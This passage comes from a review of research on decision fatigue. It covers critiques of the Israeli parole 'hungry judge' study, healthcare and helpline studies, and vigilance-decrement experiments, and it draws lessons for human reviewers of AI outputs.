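The analysis adjusted for each judge's general leniency and for the prisoner's sex, nationality, offence, time served, previous prison terms and access to a rehabilitation programme. It also adjusted for the share of favourable rulings so far that day, in case judges were working to a quota. The pattern remained after these adjustments, and all eight judges were more lenient at the start of a session than at the end.

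Danziger and colleagues claimed less about the cause than many people who cite them, and less than the popular name "hungry judge effect" implies. Every break included a meal, so they could not tell whether food or rest made the difference. They also had not measured the judges' mood or mental resources.

The size of the fall also depends on how much of each session the graph covers. The paper's graph covers the first 95 per cent of cases, and its last few points come from a small number of long sessions. According to the supplement, the fall is about 45 percentage points when only the first 80 per cent of cases are included.

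### Which prisoners came last

Danziger and colleagues argued that the order of cases was close to random, although nobody had randomized it. The judge learned the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared, and the order depended on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived. The lawyers could not see the hearings, and those who answered a survey did not think that a case's place in the queue mattered much.

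Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard challenged this in the same journal later that year. They interviewed people who took part in the hearings, including a judge, and looked at both the original data and their own. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022), a legal scholar's critique of how others have used the study, summarises their findings. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and they usually heard prisoners without lawyers at the end of a session. Prisoners without lawyers made up about a third of the cases and won 15 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for those with lawyers. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also suspected that lawyers with several clients presented their strongest cases first.

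Suppose, as an extreme case, that every prisoner at the start of a session has a lawyer and none at the end does. The success rate would fall from 35 per cent to 15 per cent even if the judge never tired. After the break, the next group of prisoners with lawyers would come in and the rate would return to 35 per cent, so the break would seem to have restored the judge's leniency.

This accounts for the shape of the graph but for only 20 points of the roughly 65-point drop. It does not explain why the success rate began at 65 per cent instead of 35, or ended near zero instead of at 15. Lawyers putting their best cases first would raise the start and lower the end, but Weinshall-Margel and Shapard only suspected that lawyers did this and did not measure it.

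Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they added legal representation to their analysis. They did not say whether it had shrunk, which was the main question. They also denied that the boards grouped cases by prison, but had data on this for only five of the 50 days. They said that cases in which one lawyer had several clients were too rare to matter.

They repeated that the order followed the lawyers' arrival. That cannot fully explain the order if a third of the prisoners had no lawyer. A board that hears lawyers' cases as the lawyers arrive could easily leave prisoners without one until last.

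### A judge who watches the clock

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, asked whether a judge who never tired and never made a mistake could produce the same graph, even with cases in random order. He simulated one as follows:

1. Create 10,000 cases in random order. Mark 36 per cent of them as deserving a favourable ruling, which was the share in the real data.
2. Give each case a length. Favourable cases last 7.37 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.21, with random variation around both.
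3. Let the judge hear the cases in order, with a limit of 60 minutes per session.
4. If the next case would overrun the limit, end the session and hear that case first after the break.
5. Calculate the share of favourable rulings among all the first cases, all the second cases, and so on.

The share started at about 45 per cent and fell towards zero. With five minutes left in a session, 46 per cent of the unfavourable cases would still fit, but only 12 per cent of the favourable ones. Since 64 per cent of all cases are unfavourable and 36 per cent favourable, the cases that fit are made up as follows:

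- unfavourable: 0.64 × 0.46 ≈ 0.29
- favourable: 0.36 × 0.12 ≈ 0.04

Only about 13 per cent of the rulings in that slot are therefore favourable, although every prisoner gets the right ruling. The longer cases move to the start of the next session and raise the share of favourable rulings there. A session also reaches a twelfth or thirteenth case only if most of its cases were short, so most rulings in the late positions are refusals.

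Step 4 is the weak point because it requires the judge to guess how long a case will take before hearing it. According to Danziger and colleagues, judges had no details in advance. Glöckner replies that a rough clue would be enough, such as the amount of paperwork or the presence of a lawyer.

When he also tried a judge with no foresight, who stops only once the time has run out, the decline disappeared. But a decline of about 15 points returned when he made each ruling slightly similar to the one before and removed the last 5 per cent of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done for their graph. A case that overruns the limit is more likely to be long, and therefore favourable, so cutting off the ends of sessions removes a disproportionate number of favourable rulings.

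Glöckner concludes that time management could explain between 15 and 45 points of the fall. He admits that it cannot easily explain the 65 per cent success rate at the start, especially for the first case of the morning, which a judge is unlikely to have carried over from another day. His explanation also overlaps with the one about lawyers. If judges take a lawyer's presence as a sign that a case will be long, both explanations account for some of the same points, and adding 20 to 45 would count those points twice.

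### Testing the proposed cause

Glöckner could not obtain the original data, but Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019), in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, later did. They accepted that the order of cases was random and tested the explanation Danziger and colleagues had proposed. If granting parole takes more effort than refusing it, a judge who has just granted several requests should be more depleted than one who has refused the same number, and so less likely to grant the next request.

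The data showed the opposite. In their main model, a refusal cut the next prisoner's odds of parole by about 34 per cent, while a grant cut them by only about 6 per cent. This is because each case the judge had already heard in the session multiplied the odds by about 0.66, and each parole granted also multiplied them by 1.43. Danziger and colleagues had found the same tendency when they checked for quotas, but had not discussed what it meant for their theory.

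Differences between judges could produce this result artificially. If some judges become stricter faster than others, a model that assumes the same rate for all of them will show the difference as an effect of earlier rulings. Daljord and colleagues therefore estimated a separate rate for each judge, and the average effect of earlier paroles fell by about half. The results for two of the eight judges still clearly contradicted the theory, and only one judge's results fitted all its predictions. The results for the others were too imprecise to be conclusive.

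This is good evidence against one account of why the judges became stricter, but weaker evidence against tiredness in general. Daljord and colleagues point out that a looser theory of fatigue is hard to refute because it could predict either more refusals or fewer. Runs of similar rulings would also appear if similar cases came before the judge together, as Weinshall-Margel and Shapard had described.

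### An effect as large as a difference in height

The psychologist Daniel Lakens objected to the size of the effect. Glöckner had calculated that a fall from 65 per cent to 5 per cent corresponds to an effect size of d = 1.96. The odds of success at the start (65 to 35) are about 35 times the odds at the end (5 to 95), so d = ln(35) × √3/π ≈ 1.96.

Lakens (2017), in *Impossibly hungry judges*, points out that an effect this large is about the size of the height difference between young Dutch men and women. If a few hours without food affected people this much, he argues, everyone would already know it, and schools would not teach and surgeons would not operate before lunch. The few effects of this size that he found in reviews of psychology are close to truisms. One is that a jury usually reaches the verdict that most of its members favoured at the start (d = 1.62).

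A survey by Danziger and colleagues supports him, although they ran it for another purpose. They asked 16 members of parole boards how a case's position related to the ruling. Fifteen said there was no relation, and none chose the pattern found in the data. The researchers concluded that nobody was arranging cases to exploit the effect. But it is hard to believe that people who sat through the hearings would miss a fall from 65 per cent to almost nothing three times a day. Danziger and colleagues replied that the fall is usually smaller, about 45 points. A fall from 65 to 20 per cent still gives d = 1.1, which is very large for a psychological effect.

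Lakens's argument makes it very unlikely that hunger or tiredness caused the whole fall, but either could have caused a small part of it. He therefore goes too far when he says the finding should be dismissed unless someone explains its size.

### New data from the same boards

*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how much of the fall is real. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study. The team collected new files from the same setting for 2005, 2006 and 2008, and analysed 804 parole rulings from 82 days. This time, the success rate fell from about 60 per cent to around 30 per cent. After adjustments, each further place in the session reduced a prisoner's chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points.

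Prisoners without lawyers did tend to come later, as the critics said. The first three prisoners in a session were 17 points more likely to have a lawyer than the others, and prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole. Multiplying the two gives a difference of about 3 points in the chance of parole between the first three prisoners and the rest. The order was therefore much more mixed than in the extreme example above, and lawyers explain much less of the fall. The decline also remained when Meier and colleagues held legal representation constant.

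They also tested Glöckner's explanation. If judges were leaving long cases until after the break, cases at the start of a session should have lasted longer, but they did not. Removing the first three or last three cases of each session made the decline smaller but did not eliminate it.

It is less clear whether the order of cases was otherwise random. In 2011 the researchers said it depended almost entirely on when lawyers arrived. Meier and colleagues instead cite officials who said the prison service set the order at random, although late vans and lawyers sometimes changed it. The argument for tiredness depends on whether the order was random.

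The same paper contains another reason for doubt. Prisoners who came later in a session were more likely to return to prison after their release, by about one point per place. Meier and colleagues conclude that refusing parole made prisoners more likely to reoffend. But the same pattern would appear if higher-risk prisoners tended to come later and judges refused them parole because of that risk.

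Meier and colleagues' estimate of the harm is large enough to make this worth considering. It implies that, among prisoners whose parole depended on their place in the queue, release prevented 64 in every 100 from returning to prison. That is possible only if at least 64 in 100 of them would have returned after being refused parole, compared with about 50 in 100 of all prisoners who served their full term. But the estimate is very imprecise, and the true figure could be far lower. Meier and colleagues also calculate that hidden differences between prisoners would have to matter about three times as much as the recorded ones to account for the decline in parole.

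A modest decline in parole therefore looks real, at least for these boards, but its cause remains uncertain. In the new data, judges also postponed more decisions later in a session, perhaps because they were tired or wanted to get to lunch.

### Time and order in other courts

*Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022) reports a much larger test, covering 96,318 arraignments before 41 judges in an American city. Arraignments are short hearings at which a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial or impose a condition such as bail. The judges worked long shifts with an hour or more for lunch or dinner. Because the breaks had set times, a judge had less freedom to end a session before a long case.

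Release rates fell considerably over the first hours of a shift, but mostly because the mix of defendants and charges changed. After adjustment for those differences, they still fell by about 6 points between 10 am and 1 pm, and by the same amount between 6 pm and 9.15 pm. They did not recover after the meals and stayed almost flat for the rest of the shift. Mental depletion should have produced a rise after the meal and then another fall. The researchers also found no sign, in 39,157 cases, that tired judges were more likely to go along with the prosecutor's request, which could be the easy option.

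*The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior* (Hemrajani and Hobert, 2024) found more support for fatigue in the traffic courts of Pulaski County, Arkansas. At arraignments, which usually last about a minute, judges dismissed around 30 per cent of charges at the start of a session and under 18 per cent at the end. Court staff told the researchers that the order of cases was random. The researchers had also expected tired judges to fall back on the maximum fine, but fines did not rise over a session.

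Hemrajani and Hobert also found no decline at full trials, where judges take an hour or two and more is at stake. They suggest that fatigue may affect quick decisions more than careful ones. But only 1,793 charges reached trial, so the study could easily have missed a small effect. They nevertheless recommend limiting the time judges spend hearing cases, as the rules for lorry drivers limit driving time, but leave the number of hours to further research.

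Smaller studies have had mixed results. *Tired Judges?* (Torres and Williams, 2022) looked at 284 bail hearings in New Jersey. Later cases and longer sessions were associated with less engagement from one judge and with changes in bail amounts. According to Shroff and Vamvourellis, the study found no evidence that fatigue made judges depart more or less often from prosecutors' recommendations. Meier and colleagues mention a study of asylum judges in which applicants heard earlier in the day did worse, the opposite of the pattern for the parole boards.

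The table puts the main results on one scale, using the same conversion as Glöckner.

| Setting | Change in favourable outcomes | Equivalent d |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli parole, Danziger and colleagues, first 95% of each session | 65% to about 5% | 1.96 |
| The same data, first 80% of each session | 65% to about 20% | 1.1 |
| Israeli parole, Meier and colleagues | 60% to about 30% | 0.7 |
| The extreme example: lawyers first, no fatigue | 35% to 15% | 0.6 |
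| Arkansas arraignments, Hemrajani and Hobert | 30% to about 18% | 0.4 |
| US city arraignments before a meal, Shroff and Vamvourellis | A fall of about 6 points | 0.1 |

The effect was smallest in the largest study, which also had fixed breaks and detailed information about each case. None of these researchers assigned the order of cases, so even the small effects may partly reflect differences between people whose cases came early and those whose cases came late.

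Order can also change decisions before anyone has had time to get tired. Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, gave 1,023 people, nearly all without legal training, pairs of life-or-death legal cases in varying order. In one pair, a hospital patient wanted to end his life and donate his organs; he had multiple sclerosis in one case and long-term depression in the other. Across the five experiments, order changed how people judged one case in a pair but had little effect on how they judged the other. With only two cases to decide, comparison is a far more likely cause than fatigue.

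Comparison can also affect longer runs of decisions. Daljord and colleagues cite research in which asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires tended to make the opposite decision to their last one. The usual explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken feeling that a run of similar outcomes is due to end. If someone reviewing AI outputs compares each one with the last, a break will not necessarily help, but shuffling the queue would at least keep the same kinds of item from always following each other.

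### Hungry judges as an argument for AI

The parole study had more than 1,400 citations by late 2021. Daniel Kahneman, the Nobel laureate who edited it for the journal, also presented it in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Chatziathanasiou shows that it has become a standard argument for using AI in the courts. When critics warn that software for predicting reoffending may be biased, supporters reply that human judges are biased too, and cite the parole study as proof. The economist Jennifer Doleac, arguing for machine learning in criminal justice in 2017, wrote that judges' decisions are "far less favorable just before lunch."

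He objects that the example makes current practice look so arbitrary that almost any automated system seems better, though he does not deny that judges can be biased or that software might help them. If Israel had handed its parole decisions to an algorithm because of the study, he argues, it would have taken on new risks and might have solved a problem that did not exist. He calls this "problem gerrymandering", choosing the facts so that a favoured solution looks necessary. The exaggeration can also damage trust in the courts. Far-right politicians in Germany have already used the study to demand harsher sentences and less money for judges.

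Chatziathanasiou goes too far in concluding that the effect does not exist. The criticisms he reviews show only that the 2011 data cannot establish it, and Meier and colleagues have since found a smaller decline. His warning still holds, because a decline of that size, with an uncertain cause, is weak evidence about whether an algorithm would make better decisions.

The parole study is also a weak basis for rules about people who review AI. Danziger and colleagues recorded how the judges ruled but could not know which rulings were right, so they could not tell a change in decision threshold from a loss of sensitivity. Testing whether tired reviewers miss more errors requires items whose correct answers are known.

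## Decision fatigue in medical and other work records

Doctors, nurses and financial analysts, like judges, make similar decisions all day, and their employers' computers record the time of each decision. Researchers have searched these records for decision fatigue many times, mostly in medicine.

### How a work record becomes a test

Most of these studies use much the same method. Researchers pick a decision that staff make repeatedly, such as whether to prescribe an antibiotic, and work out which answer takes less effort. Workplaces rarely record how tired people feel, so the researchers use a stand-in, usually the time of day or the patient's place in the queue. If the easier answer becomes more common as the day goes on, even after adjusting for the patient details in the records, they report decision fatigue.

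Studying existing work records is cheap, and the decisions in them are real. But the results are open to confounding, because the mix of cases also changes over the day. The medical journal CMAJ quotes a Toronto surgeon who tries to do easier operations first, to "warm up" for difficult ones. Patients also differ by time of day. Someone who falls ill in the evening may ring a helpline because the local clinic has closed, and someone with the last appointment of the day may want to get home.

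The other main weakness is that almost any drift can be explained as fatigue after the fact. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) list earlier findings that fit decision fatigue. These include more opioid prescriptions late in the working day but fewer painkillers on night shifts, as well as surgeons recommending fewer operations and nurses sending more callers to urgent care. Each result has a plausible explanation, but few of the researchers committed to a direction in advance. A researcher who tests five unrelated outcomes and accepts a change in either direction has a 23 per cent chance of at least one statistically significant result even if there is no real effect.

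### The best-known findings

Jeffrey Linder and colleagues (2014) examined 21,867 visits to American primary care practices for acute respiratory infections, most of which antibiotics do not help. Doctors prescribed antibiotics at 44 per cent of visits. The odds were 26 per cent higher in the fourth hour of a morning or afternoon session than in the first, a rise of five or six percentage points. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* gives the usual explanation for why a tired doctor would prescribe, which is that a prescription satisfies the patient and keeps the visit short. But a doctor who is running late has the same reason to prescribe, even if she is not tired.

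The most relevant result for rest breaks comes from Julia Allan and colleagues (2019), who studied nurses on Scotland's telephone health line. The odds that a nurse would send a caller to another health professional the same day rose by 5.5 per cent with each call she had taken since her last break. They rose by 49 per cent from just after one break to just before the next, about the increase expected over seven calls. The time since the start of the shift made no clear difference. If tiredness was the cause, it built up within an hour or two and a short rest removed it.

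In finance, David Hirshleifer and colleagues (2019) found that stock analysts' earnings forecasts became less accurate the more they had already issued that day. The analysts also relied more on shortcuts, such as using round numbers, repeating their own earlier forecasts and staying close to the consensus. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* puts the study's sample at 605,835 forecasts. Hirshleifer's study has an advantage over most of the medical ones because companies later report their earnings, which shows how wrong each forecast was. But analysts choose the order of their forecasts, and may well start with the companies they know best or care about most.

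Studies of surgery and cancer screening found larger effects. Emil Persson and colleagues (2019) found that surgeons at an orthopaedic clinic scheduled an operation for about 40 per cent of their first patients in a half-day, but only about 20 per cent of their last. The limbic's *Decision fatigue erodes doctors’ judgement as the day progresses*, a trade news report from 2019, describes a similar fall in breast cancer screening. Clinicians ordered it for 64 per cent of eligible patients at 8 am, 49 per cent at 11 am, 56 per cent at noon and 48 per cent at 5 pm. The partial recovery around midday resembles the one in the graph of the parole rulings. According to CMAJ, the researchers found no observable differences between patients at different times, but they accepted that late patients might cut the conversation short and thought that clinicians who had fallen behind might be rushing.

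CMAJ also reports a 2016 colonoscopy study in which doctors were no more likely to miss growths in the colon later in the day, even as delays mounted. This is only one study, but it measured an outcome close to that of AI review, because the doctor is looking for something that is either there or not. Most of the other studies recorded which option a clinician chose without knowing whether it was right.

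*Assessing decision fatigue in general practitioners prescribing decisions using the Australian BEACH* (Maier, 2024) set out its predictions more carefully than most studies. Using national records of general practice, Maier and her colleagues predicted that doctors would prescribe more antibiotics, benzodiazepines and opioids as the day went on, because these are easy to prescribe and tend to be overused. They also predicted fewer prescriptions for statins and osteoporosis drugs, which take more effort and tend to be underused. The odds of prescribing antibiotics were about 9 per cent higher after 15 more patients, and the odds for statins and osteoporosis drugs fell by a fifth to a quarter, but prescriptions for opioids and benzodiazepines did not rise. Three correct predictions out of five are better evidence than an explanation devised after seeing the results, though doctors who are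 behind schedule might also put off starting a long-term drug until the next visit.

### What it means that 45 per cent of tests were significant

Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, searched eight databases and found 82 relevant studies, 72 of them quantitative. About 45 per cent of the tests of decision fatigue gave a significant result in its favour.

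Chance alone cannot explain this share, since it would produce only about 2.5 per cent. Fatigue might affect only some kinds of decision, or it might have a small effect on all of them that only the larger studies could detect. It is also possible that there is no fatigue at all and the mix of cases drifts in about half of workplaces. Selective publication could have raised the share under any of these explanations.

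The share of significant tests also depends heavily on sample size. Suppose that doctors prescribe a drug to 44 per cent of patients in the morning and 45 per cent in the afternoon. With 50,000 patients in each half of the day, that difference is statistically significant. With 100 in each half, even a ten-point difference would not be. Counting significant results therefore cannot show how large an effect is, and it can credit the theory with a trivial difference in a national database while recording a large but uncertain one in a small clinic as a failure.

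The researchers registered their review plan in advance, which guards against bias in how they chose the studies but does not correct flaws in the studies themselves. They conclude that studies in the field define decision fatigue inconsistently and measure it poorly. Another review, *Clinical decision fatigue* (2025), covered 25 empirical papers and found only one that measured decision fatigue directly.

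More retrospective studies will not settle the question. Kruer, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Decision fatigue in hospital medicine*, describe their work as retrospective and exploratory, so it can suggest hypotheses but not confirm them. The study of military physicians is also retrospective. It builds on Baumeister's theory of limited self-control and cites the parole rulings as a demonstration, although testing has considerably weakened the case for both.

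### The Swedish helpline study

Andersson and colleagues designed their study to avoid both weaknesses. Two of the four researchers, Persson and Gustav Tinghög, had also worked on the 2019 study of surgeons, so they were not hostile to the idea of decision fatigue. The team published the study as a registered report, which meant that the journal reviewed their plan and accepted it, in May 2024, before they received the new records. Before receiving those records, they tried out their methods on 203,100 earlier decisions.

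The records came from 1177, Sweden's national health helpline, and covered 231,076 calls and 174 specialist nurses in the autumns of 2021 and 2022. The nurses rate how urgently each patient needs to see someone, on a five-point scale from "wait" to "immediately". A nurse takes about 21 calls in a shift of six to eight hours, with a half-hour lunch and one or two shorter breaks. Most calls last under ten minutes.

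When a nurse is ready, the computer gives her the first caller in line. She doesn't know who it is or what is wrong. At any given moment, therefore, tired and fresh nurses receive the same mix of patients, much as if someone had assigned the calls at random. The researchers used this in two comparisons:

- **Overlapping shifts.** On weekday afternoons, nurses near the end of a morning shift work alongside nurses who have just started. The first group had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and had taken about 26 calls. The second had been there for 0.6 hours and had taken about four. This comparison used 9,648 calls.
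- **Before and after breaks.** The researchers compared five calls in quick succession before a break of 8 to 40 minutes with five calls in quick succession after it. This gave 4,940 calls.

The first comparison should detect tiredness that builds up all day despite the breaks, and the second should detect tiredness that a short rest removes.

They based two predictions on an economic theory called rational inattention, in which a person weighs the value of more information against the mental effort of getting it. Tiredness increases that effort, so a tired nurse should ask fewer questions and rely more on what she already expects. The first prediction was that she would more often give her own most common rating for that type of complaint. The second was that her ratings would be higher on average, because sending someone to hospital is a safe choice when she has not ruled out a serious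 illness.

Neither prediction succeeded by the standards they had set:

| Comparison | Outcome | Estimated effect of more work (95% interval) | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of shift against start of shift | Nurse's usual rating | Odds ratio 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 |
| End of shift against start of shift | Urgency | d = 0.05 (−0.002 to 0.10) | 22 |
| Before against after a break | Nurse's usual rating | Odds ratio 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 |
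| Before against after a break | Urgency | d = −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) | 48 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. Both estimates around breaks were opposite to the direction the theory predicts, since nurses were slightly less likely to fall back on their usual rating before a break than after it. They consulted colleagues or outside experts about as often in each condition. Calls were slightly longer before a break than after it, but slightly shorter at the end of a shift than at the start.

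The same records would have supported decision fatigue if the researchers had analysed them in the usual way. A researcher who looked only at the time of day could have reported a clear effect in good faith, because nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8 per cent of calls at around 8 am, 19.3 per cent at around 6 pm and 21.1 per cent at around midnight. During afternoon and night shifts, ratings also rose with the number of calls taken.

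Between about 1.30 pm and 4 pm, urgency ratings rose by 0.18 points on the five-point scale after adjustment for the nurse's shift. The difference between shifts was only 0.07 points. The time of the call therefore probably mattered more than how long the nurse had been working, as one would expect if sicker people ring later in the afternoon.

### How large an effect could it have missed?

The Bayes factors of 22 and above overstate the evidence for "no effect" because the researchers compared it with implausibly large effects. Their planned model assumed that effects followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 rating points. The rating scale runs only from 0 to 4, so about two thirds of that distribution covered impossible effects.

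This matters most for the result on urgency at the end of a shift, which had a Bayes factor of 22. Andersson and colleagues had assumed a much narrower range of effects when they planned the sample size. With that range, the same result would favour no effect by only about 3 to 1, which is inconclusive by their own rules. A conventional one-sided test would have found a significant effect (p ≈ 0.03). This is weak evidence for fatigue, however, because four such tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about 19 per cent of the time.

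The intervals are a better guide because they depend much less on this choice. The researchers set out to detect an effect of d = 0.20, half the effect found in surgeons. The end-of-shift comparison makes an effect that large very unlikely, but is compatible with one of about d = 0.10. An effect of that size would mean that a nurse at the end of a shift rates about one call in seven a step higher than a fresh nurse would. The interval also allows the share of calls given the nurse's usual rating to rise from about 48 to 53 per cent. In the earlier example of 100 planted errors, a d of 0.10 means catching 79 instead of 80.

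Allan and Mona Maier reviewed the plan for the journal, and Allan later reviewed the results. Both had published evidence for decision fatigue, so they were well placed to find faults. Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File* shows that they improved the study considerably. In the first draft, the researchers predicted that tired nurses would make calls shorter by gathering less information, but also longer by processing it less efficiently. Allan and Maier pointed out that these effects might cancel out. The researchers then stopped using call length to test the theory and kept it only as an exploratory question.

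The reviewers also objected that an afternoon nurse could already be hours into her shift by 5 pm, and tired herself. The figures of 6.5 and 0.6 hours largely resolve this objection. Their concern about breaks is harder to dismiss, because the records show only gaps between calls, and a nurse may have spent a gap on paperwork. At the reviewers' suggestion, the researchers reduced the longest gap they counted as a break from 60 to 40 minutes, but some of the gaps they still counted may have been work.

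Allan also asked whether the nurses used decision-support software. They did, and it guides them through questions based on the caller's symptoms. The software could keep a tired nurse's ratings steady by leaving her less to decide, but Andersson and colleagues could not test this because they had no data on how nurses used it. If the software did help, the result would apply better to reviewers who follow a checklist than to those who have to decide for themselves what to look for.

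Allan argued that a changing mix of cases cannot explain every positive result in the broader literature. Hospital staff, for example, face the same decision each time they should wash their hands, and it isn't obvious why patients who need a statin would come at particular times of day. The researchers agreed that the problem varies with the setting. But a steady mix of cases rules out only one alternative explanation. Staff could still be more rushed or more bored later in the day, and Allan herself noted that employers would have reason to act on boredom too.

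As with the parole rulings, nobody knew which decisions were correct, and this limits the study more than any of these objections. If tired nurses rated some callers too high and others too low, the average might not change. The study is therefore good evidence that a day's work does not greatly change how cautious these nurses are, but weaker evidence that they judge equally well all day.

### Why two studies of telephone nurses disagree

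The Scottish and Swedish studies both concern nurses who assess callers by telephone, yet their results seem to contradict each other. In both studies, though, time since the start of the shift made little difference. Allan and colleagues found no clear link, and Andersson and colleagues found at most a small one.

The Scottish and Swedish studies disagree about breaks, though by less than their headline figures of 49 per cent and zero suggest. With about 21 calls and two or three breaks in a shift, a Swedish nurse typically takes only five to seven calls between breaks. If she takes seven, the five calls before her next break are the third to the seventh since her last one, and the five calls after it are the first to the fifth, so the two groups differ by only two places on average. At the Scottish rate of 5.5 per cent per call, this would raise the odds by about 11 per cent, or d ≈ 0.06.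 The Swedish interval for urgency has an upper limit of 0.02, so the studies still disagree, but the Swedish comparison was a much weaker test of the Scottish finding than the headline figures imply.

The remaining difference between the Swedish and Scottish results could come from how the services work, what the researchers measured or how they chose their analysis. A preregistered study that records breaks and includes longer stretches of calls between them could resolve the question. Until then, the Swedish result deserves more weight because the researchers fixed the test in advance, but the Scottish result is still a reason to study short breaks.

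The table uses the same conversion to d as the table of court studies.

| Decision | Comparison | Equivalent d |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling surgery, Persson and colleagues | First against last patient of a half-day | 0.5 |
| Ordering breast screening, as reported by the limbic | 8 am against 5 pm | 0.4 |
| Highest urgency rating, Andersson and colleagues | 8 am against midnight | 0.2 |
| Same-day referral by nurses, Allan and colleagues | Just after one break against just before the next | 0.2 |
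| Prescribing antibiotics, Linder and colleagues | First against fourth hour of a session | 0.1 |
| Urgency rating, Andersson and colleagues | Start against end of shift, same time of day | 0.05 |
| Urgency rating, Andersson and colleagues | After against before a break | −0.04 |

The third and sixth rows come from the same helpline, where comparing nurses at the same time of day removed most of the apparent effect. The effects in the other rows would not necessarily shrink as much, but the third row shows that a changing mix of cases can produce effects as large as several of them.

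### Busy doctors and tired doctors

Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking versus Doing*, also start from the idea that mental effort is a burden, but they find that doctors' decisions do change. They studied 76,001 visits to an emergency department in San Francisco. For each doctor, they added up the expected complexity of the other patients she had dealt with in the previous 90 minutes. To keep her own behaviour from influencing this measure, they predicted complexity only from what the hospital knew before a doctor saw the patient, such as the main symptom and the triage nurse's score. Doctors took patients mostly in order of severity and waiting time, so the load varied largely by chance.

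When the load was one standard deviation higher, doctors ordered 4 per cent more diagnostic tests at a time. They ordered more of the 25 most common tests and about 5 per cent fewer of the rest, which are often better targeted. They also spent about 7 per cent less time editing each patient's notes. Medication orders, which usually need less thought, did not change. The researchers conclude that busy doctors replace thinking with routine testing.

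One result in the appendix weakens the claim about the total number of tests. The main analysis covers only orders by the doctor assigned to the patient, who places about 60 per cent of them. When Handel and colleagues included every doctor's orders and compared each doctor with herself, doctors ordered slightly fewer tests when their load was higher, although the researchers write that the direction of the results did not change. The shift from rare to common tests still appeared and is the more reliable finding.

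Doctors were also 28 per cent more likely to admit patients to hospital when their load was in the highest tenth than when it was in the lowest. For this analysis, the researchers used the doctor's peak load during the patient's visit. A longer visit gives the load more time to reach a high peak, so the measure would exaggerate the effect if admitted patients also stay longer in the department. The researchers adjusted for how late in the shift the doctor saw the patient, but not for the length of the visit.

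The Swedish and San Francisco studies tested different things, so their results don't conflict. The Swedish study examined how much work nurses had already done, taking one call at a time, while the San Francisco study examined how much doctors had to keep in mind at once while handling several patients. Handel and colleagues included hours on shift and earlier load only as adjustments, so their study provides little evidence about tiredness that accumulates. Doctors also behave differently late in a shift for reasons other than tiredness. Handel and colleagues cite a 2018 study by David Chan, in which emergency doctors near the end of their shifts took on fewer patients and incurred higher costs for each.

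In AI review, whether a reviewer is busy or tired affects which remedy to choose. A reviewer who approves requests from six agents at once is more like the doctor with six patients than the nurse late in her shift. A break would delay her requests and might leave her with a longer queue. A limit on how many requests she handles at a time, like the workload ceiling that Reid and colleagues propose, addresses the problem more directly.

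Handel and colleagues simulated a related remedy, assigning each new patient to the doctor with the lightest current load. They estimated that diagnostic tests would fall from about 4.6 to 3.8 per visit and admissions from 23.8 to 22.2 per cent, with the same doctors and no extra rest. These estimates use peak load, so they may be too optimistic, and no hospital has yet tested the scheme.

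## The vigilance decrement in the laboratory and in real screening

In most of the court and hospital studies, nobody knew which decisions were right. Research on the vigilance decrement largely avoids this problem because laboratory experimenters place the targets and can count every miss, and in cancer screening, later tests and diagnoses reveal most of the cancers that a reader missed.

### Mackworth's clock

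In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how long radar operators in aircraft should stay on watch. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev) describes the test Mackworth designed. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, one step a second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, and the participant had to report each skip. Targets therefore made up 12 of every 1,200 movements, or 1 per cent.

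Participants missed far more skips after the first half hour, and they did no better for the rest of a two-hour session. People who had a half-hour break after their first 30 minutes recovered completely. Mackworth recommended that nobody should do such work for more than 30 minutes at a time.

In one variation, participants also waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Their detection then rose sharply. In another, they were warned that an aircraft would enter a danger zone after an hour and that more skips were likely then, but this made no difference. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) credit the interruption rather than the encouragement, since urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. They add that telling people how well they were doing could also reduce or remove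 the decline. Because a phone call is not a rest, these results are hard to reconcile with any theory in which watching depletes a resource that only rest can restore.

### Which tasks produce a decline

*The Watching*, another review, reports that wartime radar operators' performance declined most when signals were brief, rare, faint and simple. Later experiments added two factors, the rate of events and the need to compare them from memory. Klein and Feltmate describe how Raja Parasuraman tested both in the 1970s. His participants heard sounds either 15 or 30 times a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, which required no memory of earlier sounds. Others heard a series of tones and listened for a slightly louder one, which they could recognise only by remembering the usual loudness. Detections fell in all four combinations, but sensitivity fell only when participants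 had to compare tones from memory at the faster rate.

Later results fit Parasuraman's rule less well. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and three colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions and found some loss of sensitivity in most of them, with an average effect size of 0.71. (This is on a different scale from the d of the ego depletion tests, because the divisor leaves out lasting differences between people. If people's scores at the start and end of a watch correlate at 0.5, the ordinary d would be about 0.5.) The largest average loss, 0.91, came from slow tasks that needed no memory, where the rule predicts no loss, but only seven conditions tested such tasks.

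The most useful finding for AI review is that detections decline little, if at all, when the signal stays in view. Donald Broadbent, one of the founders of the field, concluded in the 1970s that they do not decline. Teichner (1972) compared 37 studies that used simple signals and found a small loss with static signals, nearly all of it within the first 35 minutes.

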